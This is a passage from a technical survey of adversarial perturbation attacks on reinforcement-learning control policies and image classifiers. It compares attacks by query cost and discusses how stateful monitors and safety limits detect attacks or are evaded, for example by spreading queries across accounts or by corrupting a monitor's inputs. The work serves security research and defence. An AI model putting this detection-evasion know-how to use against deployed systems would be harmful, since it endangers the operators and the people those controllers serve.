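Only reusing the perturbation is fast enough for real time. The 15,000 queries would take 25 minutes on a live driving agent making ten decisions a second, so the attacker has to make them beforehand through an interface or a private copy of the victim. In a white-box version of the attack, Tekgul and Marchal computed the averaged gradient in advance from one recorded episode, a calculation that takes 5.3 seconds in Pong, and reused the perturbation in all later episodes.

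Reusing a perturbation depends on the frames being similar. To test this, Tekgul and Marchal applied the averaged-gradient method to a classifier of ordinary photographs, where an attacker can learn little about one image from another. The perturbation changed the classifier's answer on at most 30% of the images, compared with 78% for a universal perturbation, which an attacker optimises over a whole training set. Frames from a camera on a real road are probably less alike than frames of Pong but more alike than unrelated photographs.

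### Training a generator instead of searching at every step

An attacker could also train a neural network to produce a suitable perturbation for each image. Huang and colleagues do this with SEBA ("sample-efficient black-box attacks"). The attacker can submit images to the victim, see the resulting actions and observe the rewards from the environment. SEBA's three main parts are a surrogate value function, a perturbation generator and a learned model of the environment.

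The surrogate, which Huang and colleagues call a shadow Q model, estimates the victim's future return when it acts on perturbed images. The attacker runs the victim under attack and records the perturbed image s′, the action a, the reward r and the next perturbed image. The surrogate then learns to match the target

y = r + γ E[ Q_shadow(s′ₜ₊₁, a′) ], where a′ ~ π(· | s′ₜ₊₁)

This is the usual way to learn Q-values, except that both images in the calculation are perturbed. Training on perturbed images made the attack much more effective. When Huang and colleagues trained the surrogate on clean images instead, the victim's return under attack in the Walker Walk task rose from 36 to 118.

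The generator takes a clean image and outputs a change to each pixel, limited to ±ε. It learns from two signals. The surrogate's gradient indicates how to change the image so that the estimated return falls, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell clean images from perturbed ones. The generator minimises

λQ_shadow(s′, a) − log D(s′)

where D(s′) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the image being clean and λ sets the balance between damage and realism. The attacker differentiates the surrogate, which the attacker owns, so the victim never has to reveal a gradient. Because the surrogate and the generator each depend on the other, Huang and colleagues train them in turn, keeping one fixed while updating the other, for 20 rounds.

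The third part is a world model, which compresses each image into a short sequence of symbols, predicts the next symbols and the reward from past symbols and actions, and turns the prediction back into an image. For every real environment step, the attacker can generate four imagined steps and use them to train the surrogate and the generator. Once training ends, an attack needs only one pass through the generator per frame and no victim queries.

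Huang and colleagues tested SEBA on five robot-control tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, against policies that take only images as input. The table compares SEBA with four other attacks, all with ε at 8/255. SimBA and Square are black-box searches designed for image classifiers. PA-AD and OPTIMAL both train an attack policy by reinforcement learning. PA-AD uses white-box access and is also used to test how well policies perform in near-worst-case conditions. The last two columns give the victim's return. Without an attack, it was 859 in Cheetah Run and 944 in Walker Walk.

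| Attack | Environment steps in preparation | Victim queries in preparation | Victim queries per attacked step | Return, Cheetah Run | Return, Walker Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEBA | 160,000 | 800,000 | 0 | 2 | 36 |
| PA-AD | 4 million | 4 million | 0 | 147 | 324 |
| OPTIMAL | 4 million | 4 million | 0 | 272 | 631 |
| SimBA | 0 | 0 | 400 | 52 | 69 |
| Square | 0 | 0 | 202 | 183 | 752 |

SEBA reduced the return furthest in all five tasks, though sometimes by a margin too small to be meaningful. In Hopper Stand, the victim's average return was 1.25 under SEBA and 1.32 under MAD, a white-box attack, with a standard deviation of nearly 4 in both cases. However, SEBA did much more damage than PA-AD and OPTIMAL and needed much less preparation.

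### What the world model saves

Huang and colleagues also trained SEBA without the world model. The attacker then needed 800,000 environment steps instead of 160,000, but still made 800,000 victim queries. Removing the world model made little difference to the damage in most tasks. The victim's return was slightly lower without it in three tasks and higher in two.

The formula for the surrogate's target explains why the world model saves no victim queries. The world model predicts what the environment will do next but doesn't predict what the victim will do. To continue an imagined episode, the attacker has to show the victim the imagined image and ask for an action. The numbers fit this account. Each of the 160,000 real steps comes with four imagined ones, which makes 800,000 transitions, and each transition takes one query if the attacker stores the answers. (The training schedule doesn't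 lead to these totals in any obvious way, since 20 rounds with 5,000 passes through each of two stages come to 200,000 passes.)

The world model in effect replaces 640,000 real environment steps with 640,000 imagined ones, so its value depends on how much more time and effort a real step takes. On a physical robot that acts 50 times a second, 160,000 steps take about 53 minutes and 800,000 take about four and a half hours, not counting the time to pick the robot up after each fall. The 4 million steps of PA-AD and OPTIMAL would take 22 hours. If the environment is a simulator on the attacker's own computer, the world model may help little, particularly as training it takes 200,000 updates.

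The imagined steps also require a different kind of access. Four-fifths of SEBA's victim queries use images generated by the world model. An attacker can submit these through an online interface that accepts any image, or to a private copy of the victim. If the victim runs only inside a robot, the attacker has to feed the generated images into the robot's camera channel while it is moving, or do without the world model and run the 800,000 real steps. The attack makes the same number of victim queries with or without the world model, but using the world model assumes that the attacker can query the victim on generated images.

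An attacker could avoid these queries by training a second surrogate to imitate the victim's actions. Xiao and colleagues used this idea in 2019, though without a world model. They recorded the victim's Q-values for a set of observations, trained a network to reproduce them and computed FGSM perturbations on that network. In TORCS, this attack did more damage than one that used a surrogate trained without the victim's outputs. Combining imitation with a world model could reduce interactions with both the victim and its environment, but errors in the imitated actions would add to errors in the world model's predicted images.

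### When preparation pays off

SEBA makes all its victim queries in advance, and SimBA makes all of its queries during the attack. The formula at the start of this section shows when each is cheaper. With P at 800,000 for SEBA and b at 400 for SimBA, the two totals are equal at

T = 800,000 / 400 = 2,000 attacked steps

Against Square, which makes 202 queries per step, the break-even point is about 3,960 steps. Episodes in these tasks are commonly 1,000 steps long, so the break-even point is two episodes against SimBA and about four against Square.

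| Attacked steps | SEBA | SimBA | Square | PA-AD or OPTIMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 800,000 | 2,000 | 1,010 | 4,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 800,000 | 400,000 | 202,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 2,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 404,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 800,000 | 4,000,000 | 2,020,000 | 4,000,000 |

An attacker disrupting a single episode would therefore use half as many victim queries with SimBA as with SEBA. An attacker striking at only five critical steps, as in the previous section's attacks, would use 400 times fewer with SimBA. Huang and colleagues tested SimBA over whole episodes, so their results don't show that five of its perturbations would do comparable damage. But the example shows that an attack can use few queries per step and still be very inefficient for the attacker's purpose, or the reverse.

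The break-even point moves if the attacker also pays for environment steps. Suppose that one real step costs as much as w victim queries. SEBA's preparation then costs 800,000 + 160,000w, and the break-even point against SimBA becomes

T = 2,000 + 400w

If a real step is weighted ten times as heavily as a query, the attacker has to attack 6,000 steps before SEBA becomes more efficient. The calculation still gives all victim queries the same weight, which is doubtful if some of them raise an alarm.

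This view also assumes that the attacker can use the trained generator for as long as necessary. If the operator replaces the victim after a month, the attacker may have to repeat some of the preparation. SimBA and Square don't train a generator, so they have no such preparation to repeat. Huang and colleagues keep each victim fixed, so their results don't show how well a generator works on an updated policy or how many queries it would take to adapt it.

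Work on image classifiers often has the opposite preference. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) also trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, but it deliberately avoids preparation. It trains a new agent for each image and stops as soon as it finds a perturbation that works. This makes sense if the attacker wants one wrong label. But a policy that makes 50 decisions a second presents the attacker with a new image every 20 milliseconds, which leaves no time to train an agent for each one.

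### Meeting the victim's deadline

The search attacks in SEBA's comparison have the same problem. A robot that acts every 20 milliseconds leaves 50 microseconds for each of SimBA's 400 queries, or 99 microseconds for each of Square's 202, even if the attacker's own calculations take no time. In Tekgul and Marchal's measurements on Pong, a frame lasts 16.7 milliseconds and the DQN agent left 16.3 of them free, so it needed a little under 0.4 milliseconds to evaluate the frame and carry out the action. If the robot answered at that speed, 400 queries would take roughly 150 milliseconds, or more than seven of its control steps.

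A faster computer would shorten each query, but running queries in parallel doesn't help much because most of them depend on an earlier answer. SimBA tries one small change, keeps it if it makes the victim do worse, and builds the next attempt on the result. Square does the same with randomly placed square patches. If the victim is behind an online interface, the network delay alone would far exceed 50 microseconds.

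The simulator waits while the attacker searches, so search time does not affect the returns in the comparison. SimBA lowered the victim's return in Reacher Hard from 871 to 2.7, nearly as far as SEBA did. Against a robot that kept moving, the attacker would have to use perturbations computed several steps earlier or attack only some of the steps, and would probably do less damage. Tekgul and Marchal made this objection in 2021, when they ruled out finite-difference attacks and attacks through a proxy model as real-time methods because both query the victim repeatedly. The objection does not apply to proxy attacks that finish querying the victim before the attack begins.

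White-box attacks don't search by querying the victim, but they still need time to evaluate its network. Tekgul and Marchal timed several of them on two MuJoCo walking tasks, where the attacker has 7.9 milliseconds per step. FGSM took 0.31 milliseconds on one task and 0.35 on the other. The attack that averages gradients over the first frames took 20 milliseconds, which exceeded the limit. Perturbations computed in advance took under 0.03 milliseconds to add, after 9 seconds of preparation for one task and 36 for the other. Preparation took only seconds because the attacker had a copy of the victim's value network and could calculate its gradients directly.

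*CIVA*, the attack on world-model agents, similarly divides the work between preparation and attack. In preparation, the attacker computes perturbations for 600 frames, using eight gradient steps each, to lower the victim's value estimate. These perturbations turn out to be combinations of a small number of patterns, and the attacker keeps the 32 most important. During the attack, the attacker again takes eight gradient steps per frame but adjusts only the weights of the 32 patterns instead of the image's 12,288 values.

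*CIVA* reports that searching over 32 weights instead of all the pixels makes each frame's perturbation roughly ten times faster to compute. It gives no times in milliseconds, so a reader can't check the attack against any deadline. The size of the speed-up is also hard to explain. At every step, the attacker still computes the gradient for all 12,288 values before converting it into 32 weights, so the forward and backward passes through the victim's network, which normally take most of the time, are unchanged. If the full-pixel attack also used eight steps, the two should take about equally long, so the difference may come from how the researchers implemented or configured the full-pixel version. *CIVA* does have other evidence for the restricted search, which lowered the return in Walker Walk by 26%, compared with 13% for the full-pixel search.

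Such results are harder to compare because researchers count queries differently. Huang and colleagues count how many times a white-box attack evaluates the victim per step, which is 20 for PGD, a standard gradient attack, and 11 for MAD. By that count, *CIVA* would need about eight. Other researchers treat white-box access as an unlimited supply of queries and don't count them.

### How fair the comparison is

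SEBA's advantage over OPTIMAL in MuJoCo is convincing for the tested versions. OPTIMAL did much less damage in every task despite using five times as many victim queries and 25 times as many environment steps, and giving it fewer queries would be unlikely to improve its results.

Other comparisons are less clear because Huang and colleagues tested each attack at a single budget. On three Atari games, they trained SEBA with 80,000 environment steps and 400,000 victim queries, and PA-AD and OPTIMAL with 2 million of each. SEBA again beat OPTIMAL, but PA-AD did the most damage:

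| Game | No attack | PA-AD | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 34 | 6 | 10 |
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 3 |
| Alien | 8,858 | 443 | 982 |

In Pong, the score is the difference in points, so the agent that SEBA attacked still won on average, while the agent that PA-AD attacked lost every point. PA-AD might have done just as well with 400,000 queries, or SEBA might have matched PA-AD with 2 million. To find out, the researchers would have to plot the victim's return against the number of queries for each attack. The same plot would show how much damage SimBA does with 50 or 100 queries per step, which matters to an attacker with a deadline.

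Huang and colleagues also had to adapt the baselines, because none was designed for policies that take images as input and control continuous movements. They gave PA-AD and OPTIMAL the same generator architecture as SEBA. They attribute the poor results to the size of the search space, since a policy that chooses a perturbation directly has to pick 21,168 numbers at every step. This explanation is reasonable for OPTIMAL, but it is less clear that it applies to PA-AD. In PA-AD's original design, the learned part chooses only the direction in which to push the victim's action, and a gradient calculation determines the pixel changes. PA-AD's strong results on Atari suggest that adapting it to MuJoCo may have weakened it.

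*CIVA* reports an independent test of PA-AD on Walker Walk, in which the attack lowered the return from 952 to 787. In Huang and colleagues' test, it lowered the return from 944 to 324, even though the perturbation bound was only a third of the 24/255 used in *CIVA*. The victims were different kinds of agent, and the attack in *CIVA* began only at step 200 of 1,000, which explains part of the gap. Still, the gap between these two tests of the same attack is larger than many differences between attacks that papers present as progress.

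The measure of stealth in SEBA's comparison is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It compares two collections of images by passing them through a network trained on photographs and summarising the network's internal features by their mean μ and covariance Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

A lower FID means the perturbed images as a group more closely resemble the clean ones. SEBA had the lowest FID in MuJoCo at 62, followed by SimBA at 78 and OPTIMAL at 93. Most of SEBA's advantage comes from its discriminator. Without it, SEBA's FID rose to 97, although the victim's return changed little.

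The FID measures imperceptibility only for the collection of frames as a whole. It doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so a perturbation that flickers from one frame to the next can score as well as one that stays still. It also involves no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate, so an operator couldn't tell from a value of 62 whether a monitor would catch the attack. The comparison therefore supports the claim that SEBA uses fewer interactions than OPTIMAL much better than it supports any claim about the risk of detection.

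### Attacks that make no victim queries

The extreme case in this line of work is an attack with no victim queries. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, against controllers trained to respect safety limits. They define a victim query as any evaluation of the attacked policy while the attacker trains models or searches for a perturbation. This excludes the victim's ordinary response to the finished perturbation, which the attacker doesn't use.

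The attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour (6,000 transitions) and trains three models. A dynamics model is trained on the recordings to predict the next sensor reading. A surrogate policy is trained to do the task in a matching environment over two rounds of 6,000 steps each. A scoring model is trained to give low scores to readings from the recordings and high scores to readings from the surrogate's attempts. At each control step, the attacker uses 25 gradient steps, computed only on its own models, to look for a small change to the sensor reading that would make the surrogate choose an action whose predicted result gets a high score. The attacker then adds this change to the victim's observation.

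The tests covered four simulated robot tasks and one driving map, each with three perturbation bounds. In 12 of the 15 cases, the attack caused more safety violations than any other method with the same access to the victim, including random perturbations. In seven of those 12, it also did better than attacks that could use the victim's estimates of reward and safety cost. That is impressive for an attack that never queries the victim. It also suggests that the better-informed attacks were not especially strong in this setting, since more information shouldn't make an attacker weaker.

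The approach makes two assumptions that could fail elsewhere. One is that behaviour unlike the recordings is unsafe. The scoring model learns to tell the recordings from the surrogate's attempts, which Fan, Jiang and colleagues treat as separate from recognising actual violations, so it could also give a high score to a harmless but unusual manoeuvre.

The other assumption is that the victim will react to the perturbation as the surrogate does. Yu and Sun (2022), in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already warned that such transfer is not always guaranteed. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* reports that FGSM perturbations had much less effect when the attacker computed them on a surrogate policy instead of the victim, especially in the Humanoid, Pendulum and Walker tasks. The paper attributes this to the perturbations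 overfitting the surrogate. An attacker who makes no victim queries can't discover this drop before the attack begins.

The attacker makes no victim queries but still needs 12,000 environment steps, the task's reward during those steps, and recordings of safe behaviour, which need not come from the victim. SEBA needs 160,000 environment steps and 800,000 victim queries, but the two attacks are hard to compare because SEBA's victims receive images with 21,168 values instead of short lists of sensor readings, and its aim is to lower the return instead of causing safety violations. Nobody has tested both methods on the same victim. The recordings may be the easiest part to obtain, because researchers publish such demonstrations to help others train safe controllers.

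## The view that queries that raise an alarm cost more

The break-even calculations for SEBA and SimBA gave every victim query the same weight. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue that this count is incomplete. They consider image classifiers that filter forbidden content. A social media company will accept thousands of holiday photographs from one account, but may suspend an account that uploads a handful of pornographic pictures. For someone trying to get such a picture past the filter, a query that the filter catches is therefore far more damaging than one it accepts.

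### Two prices for a query

A query is flagged if the classifier puts it in a class that the operator regards as bad. Only the classifier's output matters. A photograph of a puppy that the filter wrongly rejects is a flagged query, and a forbidden picture that gets through is not. Debenedetti and colleagues write the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Here c₀ is the base cost of any query, such as bandwidth or a share of an upload limit, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged query, such as throttling or the loss of an account. Q_total includes flagged queries, so each flagged query costs c₀ + c_flagged.

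They counted both kinds of query for existing attacks in which the attacker sees only the classifier's chosen label. They used images from ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. It has no forbidden content, so they treated each image's original class as the bad one. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a perturbation of a set size, with size measured either over the whole image or as the largest change to any pixel.

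| Attack | Perturbation measured by | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Whole image | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary | Whole image | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | Whole image | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | Whole image | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | Largest pixel change | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | Largest pixel change | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half of the queries are flagged in every row, because these attacks search for the border between the bad class and the others and must test points on both sides. OPT makes more than twice as many queries as Boundary but only 29% more flagged ones, so the gap between them is much smaller if flagged queries matter far more than the rest.

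Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both Q_total and Q_flagged because the two prices vary between applications and are hard to estimate. A reader can then use the prices that apply to a particular system.

### How expensive a flagged query has to be

Debenedetti and colleagues also modified the attacks to make fewer flagged queries at the expense of more unflagged ones. The exchange pays if a flagged query costs more, relative to an unflagged one, than

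(unflagged queries added) / (flagged queries saved)

For perturbations measured over the whole image, the paper's stealthiest attack was a version of HopSkipJump. It made 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flagged queries than the original and 350 to 1,400 times more unflagged ones. On ImageNet, the original made 953 flagged and 799 unflagged queries. At the favourable ends of both ranges, the stealthier version saves about 424 flagged queries and adds about 279,000 unflagged ones, so a flagged query has to cost about 660 times as much as an unflagged one for the attacker to break even. At the unfavourable ends, it has to cost about 3,500 times as much.

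This range combines figures from different tasks, because Debenedetti and colleagues tested three sets of images, and the largest reduction in flagged queries and the smallest increase in unflagged ones may come from different sets. For ImageNet alone, they report 1.56 times fewer flagged queries and about 1,419 times more unflagged ones, which gives a break-even ratio of about 3,300, close to the top of the range.

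The trade-off is much better for RayS. Its modified version reduced the flagged queries from 244 to 103 and raised the unflagged ones from 84 to about 287, which lowers the total cost if a flagged query costs more than about 1.4 times as much as an unflagged one. Another version made fewer queries of both kinds, so its total cost is lower whatever the ratio.

To estimate the real ratio, Debenedetti and colleagues looked at the published rules of two platforms. Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but allowed 1,000 photographs in a single album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. They concluded that a flagged query costs between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. The ImageNet break-even point of 3,300 is within that range, so the estimate doesn't show whether the modified HopSkipJump is worthwhile.

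Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) object in *Rewriting the Budget* that these modified attacks treat unflagged queries as free. Their example is an attack on X, formerly Twitter, with 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones. If the platform suspends an account after ten violations, the flagged queries use up ten accounts. But if the attacker opens a new account each time one reaches the daily limit of 2,400 posts, the unflagged queries use up about 400 accounts.

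Their own formula sets the price of an unflagged query at 1 and that of a flagged query at c*, which can take any value:

total cost = N_flagged × c* + N_unflagged

Conventional attacks correspond to c* = 1, and the attacks by Debenedetti and colleagues to an infinite c*. Salmani and colleagues adapted four existing attacks to a chosen c* and compared them with the originals at equal total cost. On one of the networks, adapting HopSkipJump reduced the median perturbation only from 2.24 to 2.13 when c* was 2, but from 23.7 to 12.3 when c* was 1,000. With c* at 10,000 or higher, all four adapted attacks beat the modified HopSkipJump of Debenedetti and colleagues. The break-even ratio of 3,300 therefore describes one attack, and a better-designed attack can break even at a lower ratio.

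The account example also shows a weakness in both formulas, which add the two kinds of cost together. Each account allows 2,400 posts a day and ten violations in total, so the attacker needs enough accounts to stay within both limits. With the ImageNet counts, the original HopSkipJump would need about 96 accounts, nearly all for violations. The modified version would need 61 for violations, but its 1.1 million unflagged queries would require 472 accounts if the attacker had to finish in a day. Spread over eight days, those queries would fit within the same 61 accounts. How much more a flagged query should count than an unflagged one therefore depends on how long the attacker can wait, which neither formula includes.

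### When a few hundred alarms are too many

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) welcome the distinction between the two kinds of query but doubt that the modified attacks are stealthy. They argue that even a few hundred bad queries are enough to alert a defender.

A fixed penalty per flagged query gives an attack the same credit for each one it avoids, but the benefit of avoiding them varies. Suppose each flagged query has a 1% chance of prompting an investigation that ends the attack. The original HopSkipJump, with 953 flagged queries, would then escape investigation 0.007% of the time, and the modified version, with 611, about 0.2% of the time, so avoiding 342 flagged queries barely helps. For RayS, going from 244 flagged queries to 103 raises the chance of escape from 9% to 36%.

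Debenedetti and colleagues could reply that an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts. In their test on a commercial filter for sexual images, the original RayS made 172 flagged queries and the modified version made 79. They estimate that, at seven violations per account, the attacks would require 25 and 12 accounts, respectively. This reply holds only if the operator doesn't connect the accounts, and an operator who pools all queries in one record can connect them.

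The cost of a flagged query also depends on whether anybody acts on the flag. Eykholt and colleagues reviewed four documented cases of evasion outside academic experiments. In three of them, the system answered queries freely by design, and the published accounts apparently did not discuss monitoring. In the fourth, a misconfigured server had exposed the information needed to obtain the model. For those systems, c_flagged was probably close to zero.

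### Monitors that compare queries

Whether a query counts as flagged depends only on the classifier's own verdict. Debenedetti and colleagues deliberately leave out monitors that look for suspicious patterns across queries, although they say their measure could include them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed such a monitor in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. It stores past queries and is designed to detect when someone is constructing an adversarial image, which usually involves many slight variations on one picture.

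Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) describe the general design in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. The monitor reduces each incoming query to a set of features, compares these with the features of stored queries, and raises an alarm if the distance to any of them is at most a threshold τ. A larger τ catches more attack queries but also more innocent ones that happen to look alike. They prove a limit on the detection rate α_det at a given false-alarm rate α_fp, which one can write as

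α_det ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) × M / (1 − α_fp) )

Here δ is the random noise that separates the attacker's queries, ‖δ‖ is its length, and M is the average distance between two ordinary queries. The ratio K_U/K_L describes how unevenly the features stretch distances, and equals 1 if they stretch all distances equally. If ordinary queries are similar, M is small, and so is the highest detection rate the monitor can achieve.

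This is a serious problem for a monitor that watches a policy, because successive frames are very similar. Suppose two 84 × 84 pixel frames of Pong differ only in the position of a four-pixel ball, whose movement changes eight pixels by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between the frames is 0.6 × √8, or about 1.7. With evenly stretched features and 5% false alarms, the limit on the right-hand side of the formula is about 1.8. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel has a length of about 0.84 (0.01 × √7,056), so the formula allows nearly perfect detection. At a standard deviation of 0.03, or about eight grey levels, the length is 2.5 and the highest possible detection rate is close to zero.

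Real monitors have looked much more reliable in some tests than in others. Much of the work concerns Blacklight, introduced in *Blacklight* (2020). It cuts an image into short stretches of pixels, rounds the values, turns each stretch into a code and checks for matches with codes from earlier queries. Eykholt and colleagues ran it with a memory of the last 50 queries against the Square attack. It stopped 76 of 100 attacks on an ordinary classifier and 87 of 100 on one trained to resist attacks, after an average of 17 and 22 queries respectively. They found no false matches in collections of 10,000 small photographs, 117,577 pictures of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands.

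Those collections consist of separate pictures and recordings. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) made a harder test by adding stills from fixed cameras. For each of five attacks, they mixed the first 50 queries of each attack sequence with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. The table gives averages over the five attacks on two image collections.

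| Monitor | Attack queries caught, CIFAR-10 | Innocent queries flagged, CIFAR-10 | Attack queries caught, ImageNet | Innocent queries flagged, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Method of Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Lee and colleagues give two incompatible definitions of their rates. One is the share of malicious queries that the monitor detects, and the other is the share of flagged queries that are malicious. The two rates in each pair would add up to 100% under the second definition, but they don't, so the table uses the first.

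Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills, which made up 29% of the innocent queries. Its 31% false alarm rate for CIFAR-10 is roughly what it would be if Blacklight had flagged nearly every still and little else. In a separate test on sequences of 50 queries, Lee and colleagues report that Blacklight flagged every sequence of highly similar images, including the innocent ones. Almost all the images a policy receives are similar, so Blacklight would probably raise an alarm almost continuously with its default settings.

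Lee and colleagues reduce false alarms with a second check. When the monitor finds a run of similar queries, it tests whether the classifier's probability for the original class drifts over time, as it should when an attacker bases each query on earlier answers. They expect no such drift for innocent images. This seems reasonable for a fixed camera, and their method flagged none of the successive stills in the separate test. But a driving policy's probability of steering left rises steadily as the car approaches a left-hand bend, even without an attacker, so the low false-alarm rates may not hold for a policy.

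Attackers can also adapt to a monitor. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) identifies false alarms and weakness against adaptive attackers as the two main limitations of comparing queries one by one. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports that an adaptive attack bypassed earlier monitors. Lee and colleagues say their method withstands that attack, but independent tests would be more convincing.

### What counts as an alarm for a policy

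A driving policy outputs steering commands, none of which is forbidden in the way a class of images can be, so the policy itself can't flag a query. An alarm has to come from an input monitor, a safety limit, a crash or a person who notices something odd.

A few trained policies are exceptions because their task is to detect threats. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) attacks intrusion detectors trained by DRL, and *A Transferable and Automatic Tuning of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concerns a DRL agent that decides which phishing detectors to run on a web page. The cost formula applies to these systems almost unchanged. In one attack that the formula doesn't cover, the attacker tries to make the phishing agent run more detectors than necessary. This raised the defender's resource use by up to 73.5%.

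For policies that control a vehicle or a robot, no study appears to have counted the alarms an attacker raises while preparing an attack, or measured how much they set the attacker back. The closest measurements are of detector accuracy. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) tested a detector on a simulated hopping robot under two attacks. It missed at most 1% of the attacked observations, but its F1 scores were only 0.82 and 0.88. The F1 score combines the share of attacked observations that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, so roughly 20% to 30% of the alarms were false. The study does not measure how much an alarm sets the attacker back, which would depend on how the system responds. In this study, the system replaces the suspect observation with a cleaned-up one and carries on. Schott and colleagues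 mention another response, skipping the observation when the agent doesn't have to act on every one. In both cases, an attacker loses one attempt and can try again at the next step.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) takes the other extreme, an alarm that permanently stops the system. Its monitor counts bad events and stops execution once they are much more frequent than normal operation would explain. The threshold limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. In the paper's experiments, this cut the average number of tasks executed from 24 to about 12, and there were no alarms in 48 control runs without an active attack. Because the attacker can cause at most one alarm under such a rule, the damage done before the alarm is a more useful measure than the number of alarms. One of the two monitors tested still allowed an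 average of 4.71 violations per run.

An operator can't just copy the platforms' rule of a few violations per account, either. If a policy makes ten decisions a second, its monitor checks 36,000 observations an hour. If 1% of clean observations raise an alarm, the monitor will reach seven false alarms after about 70 seconds of normal driving. False-alarm rates can also be much higher than intended. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robot policies that follow instructions given in words, and one monitor had a false-alarm rate of 26.5% when the target was 5%. In more than half of the episodes where the comparison was possible, the alarms came too late for a recovery. No attacker was involved in these failures, and the chance to recover often passed early, so some of the late alarms were not due to flaws in the monitors.

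Safety limits raise few false alarms if they respond only to clear dangers, such as a car leaving its lane. But they can miss those dangers if their measurements are wrong. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of learned control in mobile phone networks, points out that existing guarantees assume the monitor makes no errors or only random ones, and that an attacker who deliberately corrupts its inputs can make it fail abruptly. If a car's lane monitor uses the same camera as the policy, a perturbation that misleads the policy may mislead the monitor too. The attacker would then run the car off the road with no queries flagged.

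A crash is the most reliable alarm, but for many attackers it is also the goal. It makes sense to count crashes during preparation against an attacker who tests perturbations on a real car, because they would attract attention long before the intended attack. In a simulator, a crash has no consequences for the attacker. Similarly, SEBA's 800,000 preparatory queries would raise 8,000 alarms on a monitored interface that flagged one query in a hundred, but none on a private copy of the victim.

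*Continual Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (CARL) of False Data Injection detection* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to push a power grid's frequency away from its normal value. The attacker's reward includes a penalty p for being detected, scaled to be comparable with the rest of the reward. This penalty plays the same role as c_flagged, but it is weighed against damage rather than the number of queries. A DRL attack could use the same objective by subtracting p from the attacker's reward at every alarm, but researchers would first have to specify the monitor that raises the alarms.

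## The view that stealth must be tested on the whole sequence of observations

An attacker that is penalized for every alarm learns to evade one particular monitor. If the attacker doesn't know which monitor the operator uses, it is safest to send the victim observations that no monitor could tell apart from normal ones. Some researchers therefore judge stealth by whether the whole sequence of observations and actions is statistically normal. This test doesn't directly measure how much each observation changes, so an attack can fail it with tiny changes or pass it with very large ones.

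### How small changes make an impossible sequence

Suppose a car is closing in on a lorry, and a sensor reports the gap ten times a second. The gap shrinks by 20 centimetres between readings. An attacker with a perturbation bound of 5 centimetres alternately adds and subtracts 5 centimetres from the readings. Each reading is still a plausible distance on its own, but the gap now seems to shrink by 30 centimetres, then 10, then 30 again. The closing speed would have to switch between 3 and 1 metres a second every tenth of a second, which takes an acceleration about twice that of gravity. An operator who knows roughly how lorries move could notice the problem after three or four readings.

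An attacker who alters only one reading avoids the zigzag but still produces two unusual changes, one from the previous reading to the altered one and one from the altered reading to the next.

In *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) argue that limiting the size of a change doesn't make an attack stealthy. Whether the operator notices depends on the detection method, and the limit ignores how the system moves from one state to the next. They add that such a limit is mainly useful when the operator has a reference signal to compare with. An operator rarely has a clean copy of each image, but usually has the earlier observations and some model of what should follow.

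### False alarms, misses and KL divergence

Statisticians treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses, normal operation and attack. The false-alarm rate α is the chance of an alarm when there is no attack. The miss rate β is the chance of no alarm during an attack, so the detection rate is 1 − β. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that always raises an alarm never misses an attack.

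Let P(x) be the probability of a sequence x in normal operation and Q(x) its probability under attack. By the Neyman–Pearson theorem, the best test at any given α computes ln(Q(x)/P(x)) and raises an alarm when the result exceeds a threshold. How well this can work depends on how far apart the two distributions are. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P || Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

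It is zero only if P and Q are identical, and its unit with natural logarithms is the nat. KL(P || Q) and KL(Q || P) are generally different, which matters later. The divergence limits every possible test:

α ln( α / (1 − β) ) + (1 − α) ln( (1 − α) / β ) ≤ KL(P || Q)

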